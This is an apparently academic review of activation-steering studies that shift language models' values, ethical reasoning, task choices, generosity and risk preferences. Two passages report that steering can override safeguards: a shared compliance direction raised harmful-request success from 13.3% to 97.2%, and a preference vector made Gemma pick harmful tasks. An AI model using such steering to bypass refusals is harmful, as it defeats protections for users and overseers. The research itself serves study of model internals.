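The psychologist Shalom Schwartz describes ten basic values that occur across cultures. Nine of them belong to one of four groups.

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and challenge) |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success by social standards), power (status and control over people and resources) |
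| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself), universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) |

The tenth value, hedonism, belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with the groups in the same order as in the table and the last group next to the first. Neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, are compatible, while values on opposite sides, such as power and universalism, conflict.

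Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, turn the circle into numbers. They use a finer version with 20 values, which splits power, for example, into control over people and control over resources. Neighbouring values are 18° apart, so the predicted similarity of two values that are $k$ steps apart is

$$T = \cos(18^{\circ} \times k)$$

| Compared with power over people | Steps | Predicted similarity |
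|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 1 | 0.95 |
| Personal security | 3 | 0.59 |
| Tradition | 5 | 0.00 |
| Universalism: tolerance | 7 | −0.59 |
| Universalism: concern for others | 9 | −0.95 |

Steering a model toward power should therefore raise achievement, leave tradition about the same and lower universalism. A prompt can produce this pattern. Prompting GPT-4o toward power raised its achievement score by 0.49 and lowered its universalism score by 1.10. But a prompt has no coefficient, so we can't use this comparison to measure how such shifts grow with steering strength.

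Scores on the other values can also reveal a general push toward agreement. Every item on the standard value questionnaire describes a person who holds some value, so no reverse-keyed items cancel such a push. The push would raise scores on all the values, including those that should fall.

### Intrinsic and prompted value vectors

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, built two vectors for each of Schwartz's ten values. They collected 26,334 opening questions relevant to these values from real conversations between people and chatbots. A model answered them once without a system prompt and once with a system prompt to prioritise the target value. GPT-4o-mini then labelled whether each answer expressed the value.

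The intrinsic vector is the average activation over the unprompted answers that express the value, minus the average activation over those that do not. The prompted vector is the same difference for the prompted answers. The two vectors for the same value overlap, but each has a component that the other lacks.

The main tests used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the vector added to every token at one layer. Han and colleagues tried coefficients from 1 to 10 and chose 4, the largest that lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by less than 5 points. They chose the layer by its average score on the value questionnaire, so the results on that questionnaire may make steering look slightly more effective than it is.

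### Scores on the Portrait Values Questionnaire

Respondents to the Portrait Values Questionnaire rate how much they resemble a described person, on a six-point scale that starts at "not like me at all". Han and colleagues used the 40-item and 57-item versions. They also had the model answer the 40 items in its own words, and GPT-4o rated these answers from 0 to 10. The table gives the change in the steered value's score at a coefficient of 4, averaged over the ten values. All vectors came from English text.

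| Test and vector | English | Chinese | Spanish | French | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-point scale, intrinsic | +1.86 | +1.37 | +2.13 | +2.05 | +1.29 |
| Six-point scale, prompted | +2.44 | +1.49 | +2.71 | +2.46 | +1.95 |
| Free answers, intrinsic | +1.03 | +0.85 | +1.01 | +1.06 | +0.93 |
| Free answers, prompted | +1.12 | +0.80 | +1.23 | +1.27 | +0.78 |

The vectors work in all five languages, so they don't depend on English wording. They affect free answers much less than questionnaire scores, relative to the range of each scale. In English, the prompted vectors move the questionnaire score by about half of its range from 1 to 6, and the rating of free answers by about a tenth of its range.

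The prompted vectors' advantage comes largely from the part they do not share with the intrinsic vectors. When Han and colleagues removed the intrinsic direction from the prompted vectors, the remaining part still raised the questionnaire score by 1.62 points on average, compared with 2.21 for the full vectors. Removing the prompted direction from the intrinsic vectors reduced their effect from 1.74 points to 0.47.

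The table shows results at only one strength. From the sweep over coefficients, Han and colleagues conclude that the effect grows linearly with strength. This can't hold up to a coefficient of 10, because in a separate test at a coefficient of 5, the prompted vectors already raised the average English score by 2.84 points to 5.76, just 0.24 below the maximum.

Results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at two strengths also go against a straight line. These are the changes with its prompted vectors.

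| Test and coefficient | English | Chinese | Spanish | French | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-point scale, 2 | +1.73 | +1.36 | +1.35 | +2.12 | +0.43 |
| Six-point scale, 4 | +1.02 | −1.71 | +1.33 | +1.81 | −1.10 |
| Free answers, 2 | +0.45 | +0.41 | +1.10 | +1.42 | +0.76 |
| Free answers, 4 | +0.88 | +0.52 | +1.23 | +1.27 | +0.73 |

Doubling the coefficient turns a gain in score into a loss on the Chinese and Korean questionnaires but hardly changes the free answers in those languages. The free answers can apparently still express the value at a strength where the model's ratings no longer reflect it.

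In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, steering with a coefficient of 2 already lowers the Korean questionnaire score by about 1.6 points with either kind of vector. The intrinsic vectors without their prompted part, which have little effect in English, lower it by 1.42. These drops are averages over vectors for ten values, some of them opposed, so the steering most likely disrupts how the model answers the scale rather than changing its values.

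Values with high unsteered scores gain less from steering, as in the personality tests. Across seven models, the correlation between a value's unsteered score and its gain was −0.66 for intrinsic vectors and −0.74 for prompted ones. Han and colleagues interpret this as a ceiling effect. But the gain is the steered score minus the unsteered score, so the two will correlate negatively unless values with higher unsteered scores also get higher steered scores. If steered and unsteered scores were unrelated and varied equally, the correlation would be −0.71. The reported correlations are close to this, so they are only weak evidence for a ceiling, though compatible with one.

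### Items from real conversations

Fixed questionnaires differ from ordinary chatbot use, so Han and colleagues also used Value Portrait, a set of 284 items made from real user questions and model responses. Each item is labeled with the values it reflects. The steered model rates from 1 to 6 how similar the response is to its own thoughts. Both kinds of vector raised the scores for the target values, and the prompted vectors raised them slightly more. This test also used only one steering strength per model. The effect therefore extends beyond Schwartz's wording, although the model still answers with a rating.

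A test on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that records power-seeking and ethical violations, checks the value circle more directly. In Qwen2.5-7B, the prompted power vector raised the power-seeking score by 11.3% and violations by 12.3%, relative to the unsteered model. The prompted benevolence vector lowered them by 3.1% and 7.5%, respectively. The intrinsic vectors gave the same pattern. Vectors for two opposed values can push behaviour in opposite directions, at least at the one strength reported for each.

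Prompted vectors also share a component that is not specific to any value. Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted vector for each of the ten values, and the differences had an average cosine of 0.48 with one another, far higher than unrelated directions would have. When they steered along the average difference while a system prompt urged Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests, the success rate on one set of such requests rose from 13.3% to 97.2%. They conclude that the shared component strengthens compliance with instructions. Some of the prompted vectors' larger effect on questionnaires may therefore come from this component, and scores for the target value alone cannot rule this out.

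### How closely vectors follow the circle

Abootorabi and colleagues tested the circle directly, starting with the vectors. They assembled about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that reflects a given value and one that is neutral about it, and sampled 200 per value to build and test the vectors. They compared seven steering methods. Four start from the activations on the two kinds of answer: contrastive activation addition, a version that uses a sparse autoencoder, one that rotates the activation without changing its length (SphericalSteer), and one that moves it along a curved path (ODESteer). The other three (OPT, BiPO and COLD-Steer) derive the vector from a training objective that rewards the target answer.

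They computed the cosine between the two vectors for every pair of values, and then the rank correlation between these cosines and the similarities that the circle predicts. The table shows this correlation and the gain on the steered value, which is the increase in how often the model picks the value-aligned answer over the neutral one. Both models are base models, without instruction tuning.

| Method | Match, Qwen3.5-9B | Gain | Match, Llama-3.1-8B | Gain |
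|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.51 | +10.0 | 0.42 | +19.9 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 0.46 | +11.7 | 0.50 | +17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | +9.4 | 0.49 | +17.6 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | +9.7 | 0.31 | +6.6 |
| BiPO | 0.12 | +8.9 | 0.11 | +6.3 |
| OPT | 0.11 | +9.6 | −0.05 | +6.0 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | +5.5 | −0.04 | +7.5 |

(Gains are in percentage points.)

Average activations for each value, without any steering vector, give a match of 0.22 in Qwen and 0.24 in Llama. The activation-based methods therefore sharpen a pattern that is already present, while the trained vectors mostly lose it. Abootorabi and colleagues argue that training finds shortcuts, because any direction that changes the answer satisfies the objective. The Qwen result fits this explanation, since OPT steers about as well as SphericalSteer but has a much poorer match. But in Llama, the three methods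 with the best match also steer far better than the rest, so a poor match there may partly reflect weak vectors.

Even the best match is moderate, since a rank correlation of 0.5 means the predicted order accounts for about a quarter of the variance in the ranks. The reported p-values, some below $10^{-13}$, overstate the certainty because they are calculated as if the 190 pairs were independent, although the pairs come from only 20 vectors.

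Neighbouring vectors could also be similar because their training data overlap, since one argument can be labelled with several values. When the sample favoured arguments with a single label, the match for contrastive activation addition fell from 0.46 to 0.32 in Qwen and from 0.50 to 0.43 in Llama. Only about half of the arguments in that sample had a single label, so overlap may still contribute to the match. The match was also poorer in instruction-tuned models. In the tuned version of Qwen3.5-9B, it was 0.24 for contrastive activation addition and 0.33 for the sparse version.

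### Gains and losses on other values

Abootorabi and colleagues next steered toward each of the 20 values and measured the change in value-aligned choices for the other 19, which gives 380 pairs of steered and measured values. Some vectors raise all the measured values more than other vectors do, and some values are easier to raise, so the researchers subtracted the average change for each steered value and for each measured value. They then checked whether the remaining changes decrease from neighbouring values to opposite ones.

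With the four activation-based methods, neighbours of the steered value on the circle tended to gain more than opposed values, as predicted. The rank correlation with the predicted order, calculated from averages for each distance on the circle, was between 0.33 and 0.83 in Qwen and between 0.43 and 0.99 in Llama. With the three trained methods, it was between 0.08 and 0.20 in Qwen and below zero in Llama, where opposed values tended to gain more than neighbours.

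Because of the subtraction, we cannot tell from these scores whether opposed values fell. Suppose every vector raises its neighbours by 10 percentage points, its opposites by 6 and all other values by 8 on average. After subtraction, neighbours have +2 and opposites −2, although every value rose. Abootorabi and colleagues describe opposed values as suppressed, but their scores show only that these values either fell or rose less than expected.

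The individual entries are also noisy. Only 20 of the 200 questions are used for testing, so one changed answer moves an entry by 5 points. Averaging over many pairs makes the pattern visible.

This study has no dose-response curve for other values either. Abootorabi and colleagues varied the strength only to tune each method, and the transfer results come from the tuned setting. For contrastive activation addition in Qwen with vectors of length 1, the average share of value-aligned choices peaked at coefficients of 15 to 20 and declined at higher ones.

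### Vectors for rival ethical frameworks

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, compare each vector with the vector for a rival target, a stricter control than no steering or a matched random vector. Their targets are two ethical theories rather than Schwartz values: Kantian deontology, in which the rule behind an act makes it right or wrong, and act utilitarianism, in which its effect on welfare does. The model writes a decision about a moral dilemma with its reasons, rather than answering a questionnaire, and Qwen3.5-27B scores from 0 to 1 how far the response applies each framework.

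Selectivity is the change in the target's score minus the change in the rival's. If $K(v)$ and $U(v)$ are the Kantian and utilitarian scores under vector $v$, and $v = 0$ means no steering, the selectivity of the Kantian vector is

$$\text{Sel}(v_K) = [K(v_K) - K(0)] - [U(v_K) - U(0)]$$

Xu and Sun average the selectivities of the two vectors, each toward its own target, and call the result specificity. The unsteered scores cancel:

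$$\text{Spec} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[K(v_K) - K(v_U) + U(v_U) - U(v_K)\right]$$

An invented example shows why this control matters.

| | Kantian score | Utilitarian score |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kantian vector | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Utilitarian vector | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The two vectors have a specificity of only 0.015, because either would work almost equally well for either target. Xu and Sun set the smallest useful specificity at 1/12, or 0.083. Both vectors would still seem to work in an ordinary test, because each raises its own target by more than 0.1.

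They used three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. They built each vector from the difference between a model's activations when it was told to apply the framework and when it was given a neutral request for a decision and reasons. In the main experiment, they multiplied vectors of length 1 by ±1.5 or ±3 and added them at layer 20. They tested the vectors on eight dilemmas that they had not used to build them or choose settings. They later repeated the test with a coefficient of 3 on two new sets of eight and sixteen dilemmas.

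| | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity of prompting, 32 dilemmas | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Specificity of vectors, 32 dilemmas | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Upper 95% bound on specificity | 0.035 | 0.028 | 0.012 |
| Pairs of vectors that gave identical responses | 5% | 8% | 33% |

Prompting raised one framework's score and lowered the other's in every model. The vectors' effects stayed far below the useful margin. The identical responses are evidence that does not depend on the scorer. This helps because a second scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed only weakly with the first on the Kantian score, although its scores led to the same conclusion in each model.

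The coefficients in the main experiment were small, however. Even a coefficient of 3 was only a sixth to a half of the natural length (the length of the average difference between activations under the two instructions). The combined change in the two scores was usually below 1/12, and no vector produced a useful gain on its own target, so any two vectors would look interchangeable.

The tests at higher strength are therefore more informative. At the natural length, specificity was 0.02 or 0.03 in all three models. At twice that length, it was 0.06 in Llama, 0.14 in OLMo and 0.05 in Qwen. The OLMo result passes the margin, but both vectors lowered the utilitarian score there, with a loss of quality, and the Kantian one only lowered it more. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, built in a similar way, reached 0.28, 0.22 and 0.28 at twice their natural length, so the method can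 separate rival targets when their vectors are different enough.

The framework vectors are not. Their cosine is between 0.85 and 0.90. Xu and Sun split them into a shared part $s$ and a specific part $d$:

$$v_K = s + d \qquad\qquad v_U = s - d$$

If two vectors have equal length and cosine $c$, the part specific to each makes up $(1-c)/2$ of its squared length, which is only 5% to 8% here. The part they share points in nearly the same direction as the effect of a general instruction to apply an unnamed ethical framework.

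Steering along the specific part alone generally recovered more of prompting's selectivity as the dose increased. At its natural length, the specific part recovered about a tenth, no more than a random direction as long as the full framework vectors. Larger doses recovered a quarter to four tenths with acceptable quality, while a random direction of comparable length recovered at most an eighth. At eight times the natural length, Llama and Qwen recovered just under half, but the quality of their output fell, and OLMo wrote until it hit the length limit.

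### Do the two studies conflict?

It can be true both that vectors follow the circle and that rival vectors are interchangeable. For the vectors themselves, much of the difference comes from how the shared part, $s$, is treated. Abootorabi and colleagues subtract the average of all 20 vectors before computing cosines. If we subtracted the average of the two framework vectors in the same way, $s$ would cancel and leave $d$ and $-d$, whose cosine is −1. Two vectors that are nearly identical in use would then look like exact opposites.

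Both measures remove shared effects, so the subtraction does not explain the difference in behaviour. In the specificity formula, anything a vector adds to both scores cancels, as does anything both vectors add to one score. The difference is that Xu and Sun measure the size of the remaining effect, while the rank correlation of Abootorabi and colleagues measures whether the remaining effects come in the right order. If two opposed vectors each raise their own value by 10 points and the other's by 6, the specificity is 0.04, below the margin, but the gains could still fall in perfect order from neighbours to opposites.

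The studies also build their vectors from different contrasts. Xu and Sun compare an instruction to apply a framework with a neutral instruction, so their vectors include the effect of asking for any framework. Abootorabi and colleagues compare two answers to the same question, with no instruction to hold a value. Han and colleagues found that prompted vectors share a direction linked to compliance, which suggests that instructions to hold a value affect the vectors. However, the answers they compared to build their prompted vectors were all written under such instructions.

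Finally, Kantian and utilitarian reasoning may have more in common than opposed values do. Both frameworks call for explicit moral argument and often recommend the same action, whereas power and universalism favour different ones. The opposite effects of power and benevolence vectors in games fit this explanation, but they involve only one pair of values.

A direct test would steer toward each value at several coefficients and plot the raw questionnaire scores for all ten values. If steering toward power lowers universalism as soon as it raises power, the vector has the specific effect the circle predicts. If both scores rise at first and diverge only at higher strength, a researcher who tested only one small coefficient would mistake a general rise in scores for a change in values.

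## Choices between tasks, gambles and amounts of money

Besides having steered models describe themselves in questionnaires, researchers have had them choose between two tasks, accept or decline a gamble, or divide a sum of money. In one model, weak steering is enough to determine almost every choice between two tasks. In money games, steering toward generosity usually raises the amounts given, but strong steering away from it can raise them too.

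### A vector fitted to task choices

Gilg and colleagues built their vector from choices that Gemma-3-27B made between tasks. They collected 6,000 requests, including maths problems, everyday questions and harmful requests, showed the model two at a time and recorded which one it carried out. From these choices they estimated a utility for each task with a Thurstone model. This model assumes that the value of a task varies from one choice to the next around an average, $\mu$, and that the chooser picks whichever task is worth more at that moment. If the variation is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability of choosing task $i$ over task $j$ is

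$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-curve much like the logistic one. Only differences between utilities affect the choices. The utilities therefore rank the tasks but have no natural zero that would separate tasks the model likes from tasks it dislikes.

They then fitted a linear probe that predicts a task's utility from the activations at the end of its prompt. Predicted and measured utilities had a correlation of 0.87 on new tasks and 0.83 on tasks from a topic left out of the fit. The probe's predictions also changed with the model's preferences. When they told the model in the prompt that it adored or hated cheese, for example, the change in the probe's predictions for tasks about cheese closely matched the change in the model's choices. Across such cases, the two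 changes had a correlation of about 0.95.

### Steering two tasks in opposite directions

In the main experiment, Gilg and colleagues added the probe's weight vector to the layer 23 activations on one task's tokens and subtracted it from those on the other task's tokens. They used 150 pairs of tasks, some both harmless, some both harmful and some with one of each.

The chance that the model chose the steered task went from about 0.01 at a coefficient of −0.06 to about 0.99 at +0.06, where the unit is the average norm of the residual stream. A random direction of the same length had no effect. The result was similar for all three types of pair, so the push was strong enough to outweigh the model's usual preference for a harmless task over a harmful one. (Gilg and colleagues settled on 0.06 as the end of the range after seeing the results.)

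The lower half of this curve mirrors the upper half because both describe the same comparisons. Adding the vector to task A and subtracting it from task B counts as +0.06 if we call A the steered task, and as −0.06 if we call B the steered task. The curve must therefore pass through 0.5 at zero, and only the rise from 0.5 to 0.99 is new information. This rise is a gain of 4.6 in log-odds, or about 0.8 for every 1% of the norm.

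Other experiments suggest how steering changes the model's choice. Gilg and colleagues ran the same pair of tasks in both orders and copied the activations at the end of the user's turn from one run into the other. This flipped the model's choice in more than half of the cases, but only when they copied a layer between 28 and 34. Steering works earlier, in layers 17 to 26. It probably changes how the model represents each task, and the model then compares the tasks a few layers later, at the end of the user's turn.

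However, the model does not seem to need this direction to choose. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from the activations of every token, 98–99% of the choices stayed the same. Removing a random direction changed more choices, leaving 75–96% the same. They suggest that many directions contribute to the choice, so the others can make up for the loss of one. The steering result shows that a push along this direction can decide a choice, but not that the direction normally decides it.

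### Steering only one task

When Gilg and colleagues steered only one of the two tasks, the total change was about half as large. For pairs of harmless tasks, subtracting the vector from a task at high coefficients made the model almost always avoid it, while adding the vector left its chance of being chosen close to 50%. Gilg and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to saturation on tasks the model already rates highly.

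The saturation must come from a limit on how highly the model can represent a task's value, not from a ceiling on the choice probability. Each task in a pair is steered in turn, so the average probability of choosing the steered task starts at 50% and has plenty of room to rise. If the vector simply added to a task's value, steering up and steering down would also have equal and opposite effects. As an invented example, suppose the model can't represent a value above 4.5, the log-odds of a choice equal the difference in value, and steering adds or subtracts 3.

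| Value of both tasks before steering | Steered task after +3 | Chance of choosing it | Steered task after −3 | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (harmless) | 4.5 | 62% | 1 | 5% |
| 1 (harmful) | 4 | 95% | −2 | 5% |

If this explanation is right, the asymmetry should disappear for tasks with a low value. On pairs with at least one harmful task, pushing up and pushing down did have nearly equal effects. A second test used a persona that dislikes harmless tasks. When a prompt told the model to play an evil character, adding the vector to one of two harmless tasks raised the chance that the model chose it to more than 70%.

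The mix of items also affected the conclusion. In an earlier sample of mostly harmless pairs, pushing down appeared two to three times as strong as pushing up. After balancing the sample, Gilg and colleagues found that this difference came from the harmless pairs and not from the vector.

### Other personas and other models

Gilg and colleagues repeated the experiment with six personas, each described in the prompt: a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, the evil character, and Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences. They picked these personas because their preferences differ from one another. The vector still came from the default assistant, without any persona.

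Steering both tasks raised the chance of choosing the steered task from about 0.05 to about 0.95 on average. This increase ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 across the personas. With the evil persona, the model chose the harmless task when steered towards it. If the vector just made the model follow its persona prompt more closely, steering should always have favoured the harmful task.

The result did not hold for the second model, Qwen-3.5-122B. The probe predicted its utilities even better, with a correlation of 0.95, but coefficients of ±0.05 changed choices by only −0.05 to 0.06, depending on the layer. At the best of these layers, coefficients up to ±2 produced changes of 0.05 to 0.17, with no steady trend. This pilot used ten pairs of tasks, which was enough to rule out an effect as large as Gemma's but not a modest one. Qwen-3.5-122B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through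 only some of its parts, and Gilg and colleagues note that steering along a single direction tends to be weaker in such models.

Even in Gemma, the size of the effect seems to depend on details of the method. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier write-up of the project, reported that steering the same model had a statistically significant but weak effect.

There is also some evidence from a closed model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found directions for emotions (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*). Anthropic's summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that the directions for positive emotions correlate with the model's preferences and that steering along them changes those preferences. But the directions may not represent emotions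 as such. They come from stories Claude wrote about characters with a given emotion, and *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that this method cannot separate the emotion from the kind of situation that usually causes it.

### Favouring an option or changing the chooser

In the task experiments, the position of the vector determines which option gains. If $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the values of the two options and steering adds $k\alpha$ to option A alone, the log-odds of choosing A are

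$$(u_A + k\alpha) - u_B$$

Adding the same amount to both options would not change the difference between them. Adding it to only one option works whatever that option contains, but the researcher has to decide in advance which option to favour.

A vector for a trait such as generosity works differently. The researcher adds it to the whole response or the whole prompt, so it doesn't single out an option. It can still affect the choice by changing how much weight the model gives to some feature of the options, such as the amount that another person receives. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are these amounts, $w$ is their weight without steering and $r$ stands for everything else that affects the choice, the log-odds are

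$$(w + k\alpha)(x_A - x_B) + r$$

The effect of steering now depends on how much the options differ. Steering toward generosity should affect a choice between giving $50 and nothing five times as much as a choice between giving $50 and $40, and it should have no effect when both options give the same amount. The effect should also carry over to new situations in which someone else could gain.

When Gilg and colleagues added the preference vector to every token while Gemma answered open questions, it also changed the model's general behavior, in ways that depended on the active persona. Under the evil persona, a coefficient of 0.03 raised a judge's rating of evilness from 3.14 to 4.9, but under the default assistant the rating stayed at the bottom of the scale at every coefficient. The default assistant changed in other ways. In one example, its stated willingness to do a task, on a scale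 from 1 to 10, went from 0 at a coefficient of −0.05 to 12 at +0.05. Both numbers are outside the scale, so a scorer that accepts only valid ratings would have discarded the two most extreme answers.

### Generosity in money games

Economic games test whether steering with a trait vector changes what a model does with money. In the dictator game, one player receives $100 and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. Sun and Zhang (2026) steered Qwen 2.5-7B in this game and five others in *Persona Vectors in Games*. They built an altruism vector with the persona-vector method, using answers to 50 moral dilemmas, and added it at layer 20 with coefficients from −5 to 5. The model had to name an amount and briefly justify it.

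Without steering, the model gave $15 on average. At a coefficient of 3 it gave up to $55, more than half of its money. Steering also raised its offers in the ultimatum game, where the other player can reject the split and leave both with nothing, and the amount it chose to repay in a game where it had cost the other player $100. GPT-4.1-mini's ratings of how altruistic the answers were rose most between coefficients of 0 and 3.

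Steering away from altruism had a weaker and less regular effect. The model became slightly more selfish down to a coefficient of −2, but below that its offers in the dictator and ultimatum games rose again. An offer of $15 can't fall much further, which can explain why the curve flattens but not why it turns upward.

Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness is not simply the opposite of altruism inside the model. They found that prompts asking for selfish behaviour left both the ratings and the activations along the altruism vector about the same as they were without such a prompt. But the result would be the same if the model couldn't become much more selfish than it already is.

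The rise may also come from random errors in the answers. At strong coefficients of either sign, Sun and Zhang saw less coherent text, and final amounts that didn't match the reasoning before them. When most offers are near zero, random errors tend to raise the average. For example, if 80% of the answers give $10 and the other 20% give arbitrary amounts that average $50, the overall average is $18, which is more than the unsteered $15 even though most of the answers have become more selfish. Plotting all the offers instead of the average would show whether this happened.

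The wording of the answers changed more consistently than the amounts. In the dictator game, the word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per answer at a coefficient of −3, 0.2 times without steering and 0.02 times at +3. The model used more self-interested language in the range where its offers had started to rise.

A vector for forgiveness caused a clearer split between what the model said and what it did. Sun and Zhang tested it at coefficients from −3 to 3 in eight scenarios, most of them involving another player who had behaved badly. Positive steering raised the ratings of forgiveness in all the games. But in the trust game, where the money the model sends is tripled and the other player decides how much to return, the model sent less as the coefficient rose. The steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence carefully and sent around $30 as a measured first step. The unsteered model more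 often sympathised with the other player's difficulties and pointed to the possible gains. The steered model also acted less forgivingly in a game about costly punishment and in one about choosing a partner.

### From the dictator game to other games

A disposition should show up in more than one game, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, tested this directly. (They are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who steered the DeepSeek model.) They compared the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under two prompts for the dictator game that differ in one word, "generous" or "selfish". A sparse autoencoder split the activations into features, and 655 of the features that changed consistently across several versions of the prompts went into the vector. In each layer, the vector is

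$$f = \sum_i \Delta f_i\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $\Delta f_i$ the difference in its activity between the two prompts. They added the vectors at all the middle layers, under a neutral prompt that asks for a single number.

Allocations rose with each increase in the steering coefficient (−3, −1, 0, 1 and 3), from near zero to near an equal split. The unsteered model gave away 46.4% of the money, so most of the room for change was below its starting point, whereas Sun and Zhang's model started at 15%. Their finding that steering toward altruism works better than steering away from it may therefore depend on where the model starts.

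The scoring method could also have hidden a breakdown in the model's answers, as reading the logits can on choice items. Zhang and colleagues took the ten most probable next tokens, kept those that were valid amounts, and averaged them, weighting each by its share of their total probability. Reporting that total at each coefficient would show whether the model was still answering the question.

The same vector, at coefficients of −1 and +1, also changed the model's choices in other games. In the trust game, the model sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with positive steering and 2.8% with negative steering. Contributions to a shared pot and offers in the ultimatum game changed in the same directions. So did allocations in versions of the dictator game in which the other player receives four times the amount given, or a quarter of it.

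In the ultimatum game, positive steering raised the smallest offer that the model would accept. This is the most puzzling result, because a more generous player would accept less, so Zhang and colleagues describe the vector as pushing toward generosity or fairness. But in all of these games, the generous or fair answer is also the larger number, so a vector that only pushed the model away from "0" and toward the middle of the range would produce much the same pattern. Some of the vector's features directly promote specific words, such as "zero" in one case and "split" and "50" in another.

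As a control, Zhang and colleagues steered the model on three short reasoning problems that also require a number. In one, the model must find the price of a ball when a bat and a ball cost $12 together and the bat costs $10 more than the ball. The answers hardly changed, which is evidence against steering simply pushing the model toward larger numbers. However, these problems have correct answers, and if the model is confident of an answer, a push of the same size will barely change it. A stronger control would have the model choose how much money to *keep*, which none of their prompts does. A generosity vector should then lower the number, just as a trait vector should lower agreement with a reverse-keyed item.

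### Attitudes to risk

*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) measures in two ways how much Gemma-2-9B-Instruct values gambles that pay $0, $50 or $100 with varying probabilities. The first measure is the certainty equivalent, the model's stated maximum price for taking part in a gamble.

The second uses 3,000 choices between pairs of gambles. The model keeps the gamble it chooses, and a random new one replaces the other. Suppose that the model chooses a new gamble $z'$ over the current gamble $z$ with probability

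$$A(z', z) = \frac{\pi(z')}{\pi(z) + \pi(z')}$$

where $\pi$ is how strongly it favours a gamble. Multiplying by $\pi(z)$ gives an expression that stays the same when $z$ and $z'$ trade places. If the model holds each gamble with a frequency proportional to $\pi$, it therefore switches from $z$ to $z'$ as often as it switches back, and the frequencies stay stable. Over many choices, the share of the time that the model holds a gamble thus measures its preference for it. Statisticians call this procedure Markov chain Monte Carlo.

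For each measure, Zhu and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the value of a gamble from the activations, and used the coefficients as the steering vector. The two regressions used the same activations, but their vectors agreed only in the later layers, with a correlation of −0.63 at layer 1, 0.04 at layer 10, 0.48 at layer 25 and 0.64 at layer 41. So in the early layers, the vector depends heavily on how the researchers ask about risk.

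Both measures also reflect a gamble's ordinary value as well as attitude to risk. Anyone who wants more money prefers a 90% chance of $100 to a 10% chance, whatever their attitude to risk. The gap between the price and the gamble's expected value reflects that attitude, but the regressions predict the two measures rather than this gap. The vectors may therefore represent how attractive a gamble is more than the model's attitude to risk.

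Zhu and colleagues tested the vectors on four choices between a gamble and a sure amount, two about gains and two about losses. In one, the model chose between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. They rescaled every vector to length 1, multiplied it by a number between -900 and 900, and added it at every token. Both vectors made the model choose the gambles more often with positive steering and less often with negative steering. A third vector, the average difference between words for risk and words for safety, had little effect.

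These results show the direction of the change more reliably than its size or shape. Zhu and colleagues tested only four choices and used the same four to find the best layer for each vector, which makes the effects look larger than they would on new gambles. The best layers were 39 and 41, close to the output, where a vector can act almost directly on the answer letters. In the prompt they print, the gamble is option A. If they kept that order throughout, a push toward the letter "A" would look like a preference for risk. They didn't test a random vector, although the word-based vector, which has the same length, is a partial substitute.

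Zhu and colleagues also had the model rate the risk of 150 everyday behaviours, such as betting on horses or bungee jumping, on a scale from 1 to 7. Steering changed these ratings most at layer 28 for the certainty-equivalent vector and at layer 8 for the choice-based one. They conclude that earlier layers process risk perception and later ones process decisions. But each layer has its own vector, so the layers may differ because some regressions found better vectors.

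In the smaller Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, none of the vectors noticeably affected the four choices, because the model picked the gamble every time. Zhu and colleagues call this a ceiling effect, but negative steering could still have lowered the gambling rate all the way from 100% to zero. As with Buchan's factual items, we would need the log-odds to tell whether it didn't because the model started very far from the midpoint or because the vectors were weak.

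## Saturation, reversal and loss of coherence at high strength

Most steering curves flatten or fall once the coefficient is large enough. The score may have reached the end of its scale, the vector's effect inside the model may have stopped growing before the score got there, or the model may no longer be giving a valid answer. These causes can look alike on a plot of scores, but a few extra measurements are usually enough to distinguish them.

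| Cause | Log-odds between the answers | Total probability of the permitted answers | Written answers at the same strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the scale | Still rising | High | Fluent, often with more of the trait |
| Internal effect has stopped growing | Flat | High | Fluent, with no more of the trait |
| No valid answer | Can rise, fall or stay flat | Usually low | Repetitive, off-topic or broken |

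The logistic curve explains the first row. An example is the "dependable" scores of Feng and colleagues, which started near the maximum. The causes can also occur in sequence. A model might reach the top of a scale at a coefficient of 2 and become incoherent at 4, so its scores would plateau and then fall.

### Why most words rise and then fall

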